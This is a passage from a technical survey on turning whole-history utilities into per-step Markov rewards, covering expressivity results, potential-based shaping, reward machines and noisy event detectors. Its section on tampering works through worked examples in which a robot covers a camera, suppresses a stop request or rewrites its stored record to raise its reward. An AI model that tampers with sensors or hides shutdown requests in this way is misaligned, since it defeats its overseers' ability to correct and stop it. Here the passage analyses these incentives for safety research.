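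The test compares exact values, but a designer who only needs the right ranking could accept a return that differs from U. In the warehouse example, no Markov reward gives even the right ranking without the remembered bit. Such a reward can only favour stopping or continuing, so it ranks policies by how often they stop. The robot's four deterministic policies stop with probabilities 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and their expected utilities are 0.6, 1, 0 and 0.4, which neither rise nor fall steadily as stopping becomes more likely.

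Two of those four policies remember the request, though. If the robot can use only stationary policies and the state lacks the bit, it can only stop with some fixed probability s. Its expected utility is then 0.4s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 − 0.2s, and a reward of 1 for continuing ranks these policies perfectly. The task looks expressible only because the comparison leaves out every policy that could obey a request. Anyone checking a claimed translation should therefore look at which policies it ranks.

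### An algorithm for a known environment

The exchange test starts from a utility, whereas *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from a task in one of three forms: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A partial ordering may leave some pairs uncompared. A reward expresses the task if the returns from the starting state are consistent with every comparison the designer made. The paper assumes a finite environment, deterministic stationary policies, and a discount factor that is fixed along with the environment.

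Abel and colleagues prove that, for each form, some tasks have no Markov reward. One example works for all three forms. It has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state, with either assignment acceptable. If a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. This is true for any discount factor and transition probabilities. The warehouse robot's task has the same structure, with the request corresponding to the first action.

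A weaker requirement is that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one, without the acceptable ones having to tie. Sometimes a reward can meet this requirement when none can meet the stricter one. If the only unacceptable policy is "action 2 in both states", no reward makes the other three tie above it, but a small reward for action 1 in each state puts all three ahead.

Using a cut-off doesn't help with the task of using different actions. Starting from any policy, an agent can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If the acceptable policies are the ones above some cut-off, a path that starts at an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable policies. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be linked by a chain of such changes that stays within the acceptable set, which gives a quick check. The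 example fails it because its two acceptable policies differ in both states, and both of the policies between them are unacceptable.

To find a reward when there is one, Abel and colleagues use the fact that a policy's return is linear in the rewards. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Its return is Σ ρ(s, a)R(s, a). For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm goes as follows:

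1. Compute ρ for every acceptable policy, and for every unacceptable policy that is one change away from an acceptable one.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and each of these unacceptable neighbours to fall short of it by at least ε.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.
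4. Return those rewards if ε is above 0. Otherwise report that no Markov reward exists.

Checking the neighbours is enough, because any path of improvements from a more distant unacceptable policy into the set must pass through one of them.

The algorithm's result for the two-action example can be checked by hand. Suppose the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, and write V₁₂ for the return from taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The constraints include V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₂₁. Adding them gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. But V₁₁ + V₂₂ and V₁₂ + V₂₁ each count every action once in every state, so they are equal and ε can't exceed 0. This argument applies the exchange test to policies instead of histories.

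The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description. The description can itself be very large, since a complete ordering has to list every deterministic policy, and an environment with 20 states and 4 actions has over a trillion of them. The polynomial bound also requires that rewards can take any real value. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem for policy orderings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

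Abel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets are a poor model of what designers want, but the result shows that failure isn't confined to one contrived example. In a separate experiment, set in a small grid with a fire to avoid, Q-learning quickly learned an acceptable policy from a reward the algorithm had constructed, so a reward found this way can be usable for training.

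The main limitation for safety results is that the designer must know the environment's transition probabilities. The algorithm can search for one reward that works in several listed environments with the same states and actions, but there may be no such reward even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with two aisles, and the designer ranks policies by the number of aisles in which the robot gives way. In a warehouse where the robot visits both aisles equally often, the reward for giving way must be the same in each aisle. In a warehouse where it visits aisle A twice as often as aisle B, the reward per visit must be twice as large in B, so no single reward works in both warehouses.

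### Axioms that do not mention the environment

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They look for the conditions under which a Markov reward captures that goal, without assuming any particular environment.

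Four of their conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- *Completeness*: the preference compares any two distributions.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

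The fifth condition concerns time. Let t be a single step, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be the distribution A with t placed in front of every history. For each t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the following two gambles are equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

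In terms of utilities, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Putting the same step t before two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), which depends only on the step. When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and it makes no difference which of the two futures the extra step delays.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when some reward r and discount γ give a utility with

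u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, and the expected value of u reproduces the preference. To get the formula from the axioms, assign the empty history a utility of 0 and define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Setting B to the empty history in the fifth axiom then gives the result. A revised version of the paper adds a formalisation of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4. Without the fifth axiom, the other four still guarantee a per-step reward, but one that may depend on the whole history.

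The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step, which makes the theorem more permissive than the exchange test. Standard algorithms use a constant discount, a difference that Subramani and colleagues also point out. Suppose stopping is better than continuing by 1 after a request and by 0.5 otherwise. No Markov reward fits with a fixed discount, but one does if the discount is twice as large after a request. A varying discount cannot fix the original warehouse task, where stopping is better by 1 after a request and worse by 1 without one, because a discount can shrink a difference but cannot change its sign.

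That is also the main point of Bowling and colleagues' reply to Abel and colleagues, whose counterexamples they divide into two types. In one type, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with the same distribution over histories are equally good, which excludes such tasks. This exclusion doesn't matter when translating a whole-history utility, because the utility can't distinguish those policies either. The task of using different actions is of the other type, and it violates the fifth axiom. The agent should prefer action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2, so its preference between the same two futures depends on which action it has already taken.

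Preferring to stop when asked and carry on otherwise is reasonable, even though it violates the fifth axiom. A violation of that axiom suggests that a single step doesn't record enough of the past, and Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the counterexample by enlarging the state. If a preference violates any of the first four axioms, however, no whole-history utility represents it, so enlarging the state doesn't help.

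Skalse and Abate consider the axioms difficult to use. The axioms also apply to all distributions, including ones that no policy can produce in a given environment, so a preference can violate the fifth axiom and still have a suitable Markov reward in that environment.

### Several goals at once, and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate give conditions that are easier to apply to specific families of tasks. They find that Markov rewards can't express most multi-objective, risk-averse, or modal tasks, where modal tasks concern what the agent could have done. "Most" here means most tasks within each family, not most of all possible policy orderings.

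In a multi-objective task, the designer has several rewards with expected returns J₁, …, J_k, and a rule that ranks policies by these returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Rules that aren't equivalent to a weighted sum therefore have no Markov reward. These include judging a policy by its lowest return, counting how many returns reach their thresholds, and maximising one return once another is high enough, except in trivial cases, such as when the same return is the lowest under every policy.

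The theorem also excludes ranked goals, in which J₂ matters only for breaking ties in J₁. This is relevant to corrigibility because a designer may want obedience to shutdown commands to come before performance. Giving obedience a weight of 1,000 doesn't guarantee that priority, because an agent can often give up as little obedience as it likes by randomising. Losing 0.0005 in J₁ lowers the weighted total by 0.5, so a gain of 1 in J₂ outweighs it, and the designer wanted to forbid that trade. A larger weight shrinks the loss the agent would accept but doesn't eliminate it. The result holds whenever two of the rewards each distinguish between some policies and their rankings of the policies are neither identical nor exactly opposite.

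If we compare only deterministic stationary policies, a large enough weight on J₁ works in any one finite environment. There are finitely many such policies, so their differences in J₁ have a smallest non-zero value, and some weight makes that value outweigh every difference in J₂. However, the required weight depends on the environment, and algorithms that explore at random also use policies outside this set.

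Many multi-objective tasks cannot be expressed by any whole-history utility, so the question of converting that utility into per-step rewards does not arise. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected number of collisions to at most 0.01. Plan A delivers 10 parcels with 0.01 expected collisions, and plan B delivers 12 with 0.02. B breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed before either plan, and the robot stays switched off on heads. A then delivers 5 parcels on average with 0.005 expected collisions, while B delivers 6 with 0.01. Both are within the limit, so B is better. Bowling and colleagues use a reversal of this kind to show that constrained goals can violate independence, an axiom that any goal expressed by a whole-history utility must satisfy.

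Ranked goals, such as obedience first and performance second, violate continuity. Suppose A and B are equally obedient, A performs better than B, and C is less obedient than both. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any mixture that includes C is worse than B, however small C's share, and A alone is better than B.

Risk aversion, by contrast, can often be represented by a utility over whole histories. An agent that prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 11 could be maximising the expected value of √G, where G is the return. The exchange test shows that a Markov reward can't represent this preference. Suppose two pasts are worth 0 and 16, two continuations are worth 9 and 0, and there is no discounting. One pairing gives √(0 + 9) + √(16 + 0) = 7, and the other gives √(0 + 0) + √(16 + 9) = 5. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on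 how much the agent has already collected, so the reward must depend on the running total.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions identically, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's. They need γ ≥ 0.5 to construct sequences whose returns fill the whole range between two extremes. They don't know whether the theorem holds below 0.5, but in practice γ is usually at least 0.9.

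The condition about all sequences matters more, since most environments can't produce all of them. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. The exchange test gives the same result, because no two pasts lead to the same state. Skalse and Abate consider this of little help, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

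### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues place these results in a single comparison of 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they establish whether, in every finite environment, the first can express all the rankings of stationary policies that the second can.

The most useful distinction on the map for translating between formalisms is whether a formalism transforms the return before or after averaging over histories. Taking the square root of each history's return and then averaging gives a whole-history utility, but applying a threshold to the average generally doesn't. Subramani and colleagues prove that transforming before averaging is exactly as expressive as arbitrary whole-history utilities. They choose a Markov reward and a discount under which no two histories have the same return.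 Each return therefore identifies one history, and an arbitrary function of the return can assign that history any utility. They acknowledge that this requires unlimited numerical precision, which computers don't have.

| Task | Markov reward | Reward with finite memory | Whole-history utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different action in each of two states | no | yes | yes |
| Never enter the stairwell, over an endless run | no | no | yes |
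| Give a trajectory at least a threshold probability | no | no | no |
| Rank one goal strictly above another | no | no | no |

The formalisms can't be ranked in a single order of expressiveness. A formula of linear temporal logic is either true or false of a history, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order, but a Markov reward can. Average reward doesn't depend on any finite opening stretch of a history, so a theorem about it, such as Turner and colleagues' result on avoiding shutdown, needs a separate check before anyone applies it to discounted reward.

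Some of the positive results do not carry over to policies with memory, but all of the impossibility results do, because a ranking of all policies includes a ranking of the stationary ones.

### Never break the vase

A numerical example shows how inaccurate a per-step reward can be on a task like the stairwell one. Suppose a robot should never break a vase, and an endless history scores 1 if the vase survives and 0 otherwise. As in the stairwell task, if the robot has any constant chance ε > 0 of breaking the vase at each step, its expected score is 0.

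The obvious per-step version is a charge of 1 at the moment the vase breaks. The break comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ, so the expected discounted charge is

Σ γᵗ(1 − ε)ᵗε = ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this policy's discounted penalty is only about 0.091, on a scale where perfect care gets 0 and smashing the vase at once gets 1. The whole-history utility, however, rates the policy the same as smashing the vase at once.

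| Chance of breaking per step | Expected score, endless run | Expected charge, γ = 0.99 | Chance that the vase survives 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.905 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.00004 |

If carelessness at ε = 0.001 saves enough time to earn an extra 0.001 per step forever, the robot gains 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 and loses 0.091, so it chooses to be careless. Raising the charge to 1,000 prevents this at ε = 0.001. But if a policy with ε = 0.0000001 earns the same bonus, its expected charge is about 0.01, so it still has a net gain. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the expected loss at ε = 0.001 from 0.091 to 0.909, but carelessness is again worthwhile at a smaller ε.

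With discounting, the continuity argument from the stairwell example rules out every bounded reward, with or without a finite memory. When γ = 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries about 0.004 per cent of the total weight, and a tiny ε hardly changes what happens in those first 1,000 steps. The argument does not apply to average reward. If the robot earns 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, its long-run average is 1 when ε is zero and 0 otherwise, which matches the utility exactly.

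A designer probably would not want that match. The endless-run score treats a one-in-a-billion chance of breakage per step as no better than immediate breakage. For a robot with a working life of 1,000 steps, the last column of the table is closer to what its owner cares about, and a per-step reward can reproduce it. The discontinuity matters mainly when a safety theorem depends on breakage never occurring over an unlimited future.

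A discounted reward can reproduce even the endless-run ranking if it can depend on the time step and grow without limit. If the penalty for a break at step t is 1/γᵗ, discounting reduces it to 1, so the expected discounted penalty is the probability that the vase ever breaks. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a break at step 1,000 would be about 23,000 before discounting.

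## Building the per-step reward: differences, memory and reward machines

Dividing a late penalty by γᵗ, as in the vase example, is a trick that turns nearly any whole-history utility U into per-step rewards.

### Paying the change in a provisional score

Give every partial history hₜ a *provisional score* W(hₜ). The designer can choose these scores freely, except that a complete history's score must be its utility, so W(hₙ) = U(hₙ). Then pay the change in the score at each step, divided by the discount:

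rₜ = [W(hₜ₊₁) − W(hₜ)] / γᵗ.

In the return, γᵗ multiplies rₜ and cancels the division. Each intermediate score then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the last score and the first:

Σ γᵗrₜ = [W(h₁) − W(h₀)] + [W(h₂) − W(h₁)] + … + [W(hₙ) − W(hₙ₋₁)] = U(hₙ) − W(h₀).

W(h₀) depends only on the first observation, which comes before the agent acts, so no policy can change its expected value. The return therefore ranks all policies exactly as U does, including policies that randomise or use memory. This holds in every environment, because the cancellation happens within each history.

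For the vase, W is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. A designer could keep W at 0 until the end and give all of U as reward in the last step, but the agent would get no feedback before then. Setting W to a forecast of U rewards the agent as soon as the forecast improves. A bad forecast may slow learning, but it can't change the ranking, because the intermediate scores cancel whatever their values.

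The drawback is that late rewards can be very large. At γ = 0.9, a change of 1 in the provisional score at step 50 requires a reward of 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194.

| Step of the change | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 37,649 | 2.7 | 1.11 |

Rewards that vary this much make learning unstable, because one rare event late in a run can overwhelm the learner's earlier estimates. Some training code also caps rewards, and a cap of 1 would cut the reward of 194 to about half a per cent of what the designer intended. If the histories are finite and the designer can choose the discount, setting γ = 1 avoids the problem.

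For an endless history, the discounted sum of the first T rewards, W(h_T) − W(h₀), approaches U − W(h₀) only if the provisional score W converges to U along the history. If the scores also stay within fixed bounds, the expected values converge too. For "never enter the stairwell", W converges to U because it equals 1 until the robot enters and 0 afterwards.

No provisional score W, computed from the history so far, converges to 1 on every history in which the robot visits the charging dock infinitely often and to 0 on every other history. If one did, we could have the robot visit the dock repeatedly until W exceeds 2/3, then keep it away until W falls below 1/3, and repeat. Each phase would end, because W would converge to 1 if the robot kept visiting forever and to 0 if it stayed away forever. The resulting history would contain infinitely many visits, but W would not converge on it. Since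 the running total of any per-step reward is itself a provisional score, no per-step reward has a return equal to this utility on every history, even if the reward depends on the whole past.

Keeping the rewards bounded is a stricter requirement. It is possible exactly when there is a constant C such that any two histories that agree for the first t steps differ in utility by at most Cγᵗ. In that case, setting W(hₜ) to the lowest utility of any history that begins with hₜ gives rewards between 0 and C. The stairwell utility does not meet this condition, because the robot can lose the full point at any step, however late.

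### A safety term that cancels itself

Dividing by γᵗ requires a clock and produces awkward numbers, so a designer may be tempted by a tidier formula:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The *potential*, Φ, assigns a fixed number to each state, such as 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proposed it as a way to speed up learning without changing what the agent should learn.

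Badly chosen extra rewards, even when meant only as hints, can change which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 per move until it reaches a goal worth 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so circling forever earns more than reaching the goal. Researchers who trained an agent to ride a bicycle in 1998 had this problem, and their agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3 and the two moves earn 2 − 4 = −2 in total.

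The formula is safe for this purpose because of the same cancellation as before. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the shaping terms over T steps add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), does not depend on the policy, so the shaped reward ranks all policies as the original reward did.

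That helps if the goal is faster learning, but it is a problem if the goal is to protect the vase. At γ = 0.9, the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 for every step that the vase stays intact and a penalty of 1 when it breaks. A penalty of 0.1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so keeping the vase is penalized as much as smashing it. The table shows the total that this formula and two similar ones each add to the return.

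| Amount added at each step | Vase breaks at step 0 | Breaks at step 50 | Never breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| [Φ(next) − Φ(now)] / γᵗ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Φ(next) − Φ(now) | −1 | −0.005 | 0 |
| γΦ(next) − Φ(now) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the first formula reproduces the utility. The second barely penalizes late breakage, and the third doesn't change what the agent should do. Because the three look alike, anyone checking a proposed safety term should sum it over a few complete histories, particularly if it penalizes a drop in some score, as impact penalties do.

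The cancellation also works from any later state. Klassen presents a proof that shaping lowers the expected return of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowledge of the environment's transitions, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

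A Q-learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. A safety term of this form may make the robot more careful early in training, but the effect fades as the estimates improve.

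Making Φ depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the sum cancels in the same way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses this fact to extend shaping to potentials that can depend on any variables, without changing the optimal policies.

The main exception is training in finite episodes, where the end term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and depends on where the agent finishes. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this can change the optimal policy, and describes a standard remedy from 2017, which sets the potential of every final state to zero.

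That remedy would break the difference construction, which is itself a form of shaping with potential W(hₜ)/γᵗ. Putting this potential into the shaping formula gives [W(hₜ₊₁) − W(hₜ)]/γᵗ. In the discounted sum, the discount cancels the potential's denominator, so the end term is W(h_T), which is the utility. Code that automatically zeroes the final potential would therefore delete the utility. The usual guarantee, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states it, requires a potential that doesn't vary with time, so it doesn't cover this one anyway.

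### Adding memory to the state

Under the difference construction, the reward can depend on the past, but algorithms such as Q-learning assume a Markov reward. The designer can make the reward Markov by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. The resulting *augmented state* is a pair (sₜ, mₜ), where mₜ is a record that a fixed rule updates at each step from its old value and the latest transition. The agent's policy must also take this record as input.

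At the extreme, the record is the entire history, as in Holtman's world states. Every utility over finite histories then has a Markov reward, but learning becomes impractical. Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, and a state that contains the whole past never occurs twice in one run. If a robot gets one of two observations and chooses one of two actions at each step, it has 4²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Neural networks can generalise from similar histories, but without the guarantee. Subramani and colleagues describe arbitrary functions of trajectories as generally intractable to optimise.

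A smaller record is usually enough. For histories of fixed length, two pasts that lead to the same state at the same time need different records only if they fail the exchange test. The warehouse robot's single bit at most doubles the number of states. The factor 1/γᵗ also requires recording the step number, which multiplies the number of states by the length of the run unless the environment already contains a clock.

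### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is a systematic way to write down such a record together with the rewards that depend on it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop an idea that they first published in 2018. A machine consists of:

- a finite set of machine states, including a start state and possibly some end states;
- a list of events, with a *labelling function* that reports which of them occurred in the latest transition of the environment;
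- a transition rule, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the reported events;
- an output rule, which gives each machine state its own Markov reward function. In a *simple* reward machine, the output is just a number that depends on the machine state and the events.

To build one for the warehouse robot, extend the example to a whole shift, in which the robot should work until a request arrives and stop at the next step. The events that matter are "a request arrives" and "the robot stops". The only past fact that matters is whether a request has already come, so the machine needs the states *not asked*, where it starts, and *asked*, plus an end state, *finished*. The remaining work is to fill in what follows from each combination:

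| Machine state | Events in this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not asked | robot works, no request | not asked | 0 |
| not asked | robot works, request arrives | asked | 0 |
| not asked | robot stops | finished | −1 |
| asked | robot stops | finished | 0 |
| asked | robot works | finished | −1 |

In the original one-decision example, a penalty of −1/γ instead of −1 gives the same four utilities as before, minus 1.

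Over a longer shift, discounting would make the penalty for late disobedience small. A penalty of 1/γᵗ at step t prevents this, but the machine then needs about two states for every step of the shift, unless its output can depend on a clock in the environment.

To train an agent, the designer runs the machine alongside the environment and treats each pair of an environment state s and a machine state u as one state. If p gives the environment's transition probabilities, δ is the machine's transition rule and L is the labelling function, the combined probabilities are

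p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The pairs form an ordinary MDP. Any policy on the pairs has the same expected return in this MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached, so standard algorithms apply unchanged. A warehouse with 500 positions gives 1,000 pairs, not counting those in which the machine has finished.

### Reusing one experience for every machine state

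In the combined process, the chance of reaching s′ depends on s and a but not on u. The learner can therefore work out the reward and next machine state that any transition would have produced from every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a learning method where, after each real step from s to s′, the program looks up both for every machine state and gives the learner all of the results as experiences.

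Suppose the robot stops in aisle 3 when nobody has asked. It receives −1 and the shift ends. The program also adds an experience in which the same stop follows a request and earns 0. The robot can then learn about obeying requests even when nobody has made one, which is useful if real requests are rare in training.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this method still converges to an optimal policy, because every added experience has the same probability as it would in reality. The proof relies on the environment behaving the same way in every machine state. If a person who has just asked the robot to stop then walks towards it, s has to include the fact that they asked.

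In one test, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints had 1,000 time steps to run back and forth between two points as often as it could. The reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 per lap, with a small penalty for large forces on the joints. Averaged over 20 runs, the learner that reused its experience completed 9 laps by the end of training. Another method, which learned a separate skill for reaching each point, completed about 6 because it ran at full speed and overshot the turns. Without experience reuse or separate skills, the same underlying algorithm did no better than random movement, even after 30 million steps.

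Reuse worked less well on a second task, in which the robot had to reach a distant point and earned a reward of 1,000 only on arrival. With reuse, the robot got there in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, while with separate skills it needed fewer than 90. Reuse helps only when what the agent does in one machine state would have been useful in another. In the second task, the robot had to reach the same distant point before any reward appeared, whichever machine state it was in.

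Toro Icarte and colleagues also speed up learning by computing a shaping potential from the machine. In one of their examples, an agent should deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. At γ = 0.9, the agent receives a shaped reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee. But it gains nothing over waiting forever, which gives 0.09 per step and so the same discounted total of 0.9.

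### Counting and timing

A machine with a finite number of states can't count without limit. Suppose a robot may take crates from a shelf and must return as many as it took. If the machine has k states, two of the k + 1 counts from 0 to k must lead to the same state, and from then on the machine gives the same rewards in both cases. The machine can count to a known maximum, but every extra crate needs another state. In general, a reward machine can distinguish between histories only by properties that a finite automaton can recognise. The risk-averse agent that maximises the square root of its return also needs an unlimited record if its running total can take infinitely many values.

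Several extensions relax this limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item can be removed. The machine can add an item for each crate taken and remove one for each crate returned, and the counts match when the stack is empty. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) uses counters instead. The extra memory becomes part of the state, so the learner again has more states to visit.

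Ordinary reward machines also can't express "stop within three seconds". *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces *timed reward machines*, which have clocks that transitions can test and reset. The agent can choose how long to wait before each action, and the discount depends on the elapsed time.

If time is continuous, there may be no optimal policy. In an example by Roy and colleagues, the agent must wait for more than zero seconds, but its return falls the longer it waits. The return approaches 11.3 as the delay shrinks but never reaches it, so a theorem about "the optimal policy" does not apply. Their algorithm therefore aims for a policy whose value is within a chosen distance of the best value.

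Experiments by Roy and colleagues also show how much adding memory enlarges the process. A standard taxi simulation has 500 states. With a six-state machine and whole-number clocks, the combined process has 51,000 states, and with continuous time it has about 1.4 million, even after they group similar clock readings. But the learner visited only 1,050 states in the first case and 3,148 in the second, since most combinations never come up. Learning can therefore be much easier than the size of the combined process suggests.

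### When the labels are wrong

A reward machine gives the right rewards only if its event detectors are accurate. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detection and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A detection error also affects the reward for longer than it would with a Markov reward. If the robot's microphone misses a request, the machine stays in *not asked* until someone repeats the request, and meanwhile it penalises the robot for stopping.

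Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how little a good detector may prove. Their office has 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. A coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When it fires, the probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65,

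because the many squares without coffee produce a fair number of false alarms. Stop requests might be much rarer. If one arrives in every 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives a probability of only 9 per cent that a detected request is real.

Their solution is to track the probability of each machine state instead of assuming the machine is in one particular state. After the coffee sensor fires, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.65 to having the coffee and 0.35 to still needing it, and its policy can take both into account. The reward at each step is the increase in the probability that the task has succeeded, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed. Agents trained this way, with machines learned from noisy data, did about as well as agents with hand-made machines and better than agents that had to learn their own memory with a recurrent neural network. The method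 assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, which a human supervisor might have to judge.

Other recent work tries to avoid hand-written detectors. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) does not use a separate labelling function, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from descriptions in ordinary language and links their events to images. These methods save the designer work, but the reward still depends on classifying what happened, and the classification can be wrong.

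### Tampering with the record

So far the errors have been accidental. Parac and colleagues give each sensor fixed error rates that the agent's actions can't change. But a real robot might be able to cover a camera, muffle a microphone or overwrite the memory that stores the reward machine's state, and it may have a reason to do so once its reward depends on a record.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on a camera that reports whether a vase is intact. Driving carelessly saves time worth 0.2 but always breaks the vase, and the robot loses 1 if the camera reports the break. Careful driving therefore earns 0, and careless driving earns −0.8. If the robot can first cover the camera for a penalty of 0.05, covering it and driving carelessly earns 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 and becomes the best policy. A utility that depends on the actual vase would give that policy −0.85. The two objectives agree on every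 history in which the camera works, but maximizing the reward now leads the robot to cover it.

The same can happen with requests to stop. In the warehouse robot's reward machine, the best possible return is 0 whether or not a request arrives, so the robot gains nothing by hiding one. If the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each step of work, then at γ = 0.9 a request cuts off up to 1 in discounted future reward, which the robot can preserve by keeping the record at *not asked*.

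An agent can have a reason to tamper with its sensors even without memory, because a Markov reward may depend on them too. A stored record gives it something else to tamper with, even long after the event. With the difference construction, changing the record from "broken" back to "intact" at step 50 gives a reward of about 194, which is worth 1 after discounting and cancels the whole penalty. However often the robot edits the record, its discounted rewards still add up to the last provisional score minus the first, so it can't gain more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The reward machine that gives 1,000 per lap has no such limit for each run, and an agent that could trigger the sensors at both ends in turn would collect the reward without running.

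Tracking probabilities doesn't remove the incentive. Parac and colleagues reward the agent for increases in the estimated probability of success, so the agent also gets reward for anything that raises the estimate without making success more likely.

Translating a safety theorem for whole-history utilities into per-step rewards by adding memory therefore requires an extra premise, that either no available policy can falsify the record or falsifying it never gains the agent more than it loses. Holtman's proof builds this premise into its world states. For a physical robot, whether the premise holds depends on whether the robot can access the microphone, the wiring or the memory chip.

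## Checking for time inconsistency

Even with an accurate record, a per-step reward may not produce the behaviour that a whole-history theorem guarantees, because most agents choose again at every step. An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it prefers one plan now and a different one later without having learned anything new. Suppose a theorem shows that the best plan at the start includes accepting shutdown. A time-inconsistent agent may have dropped that plan by the time the shutdown request comes.

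### Keeping one utility or restarting the sum

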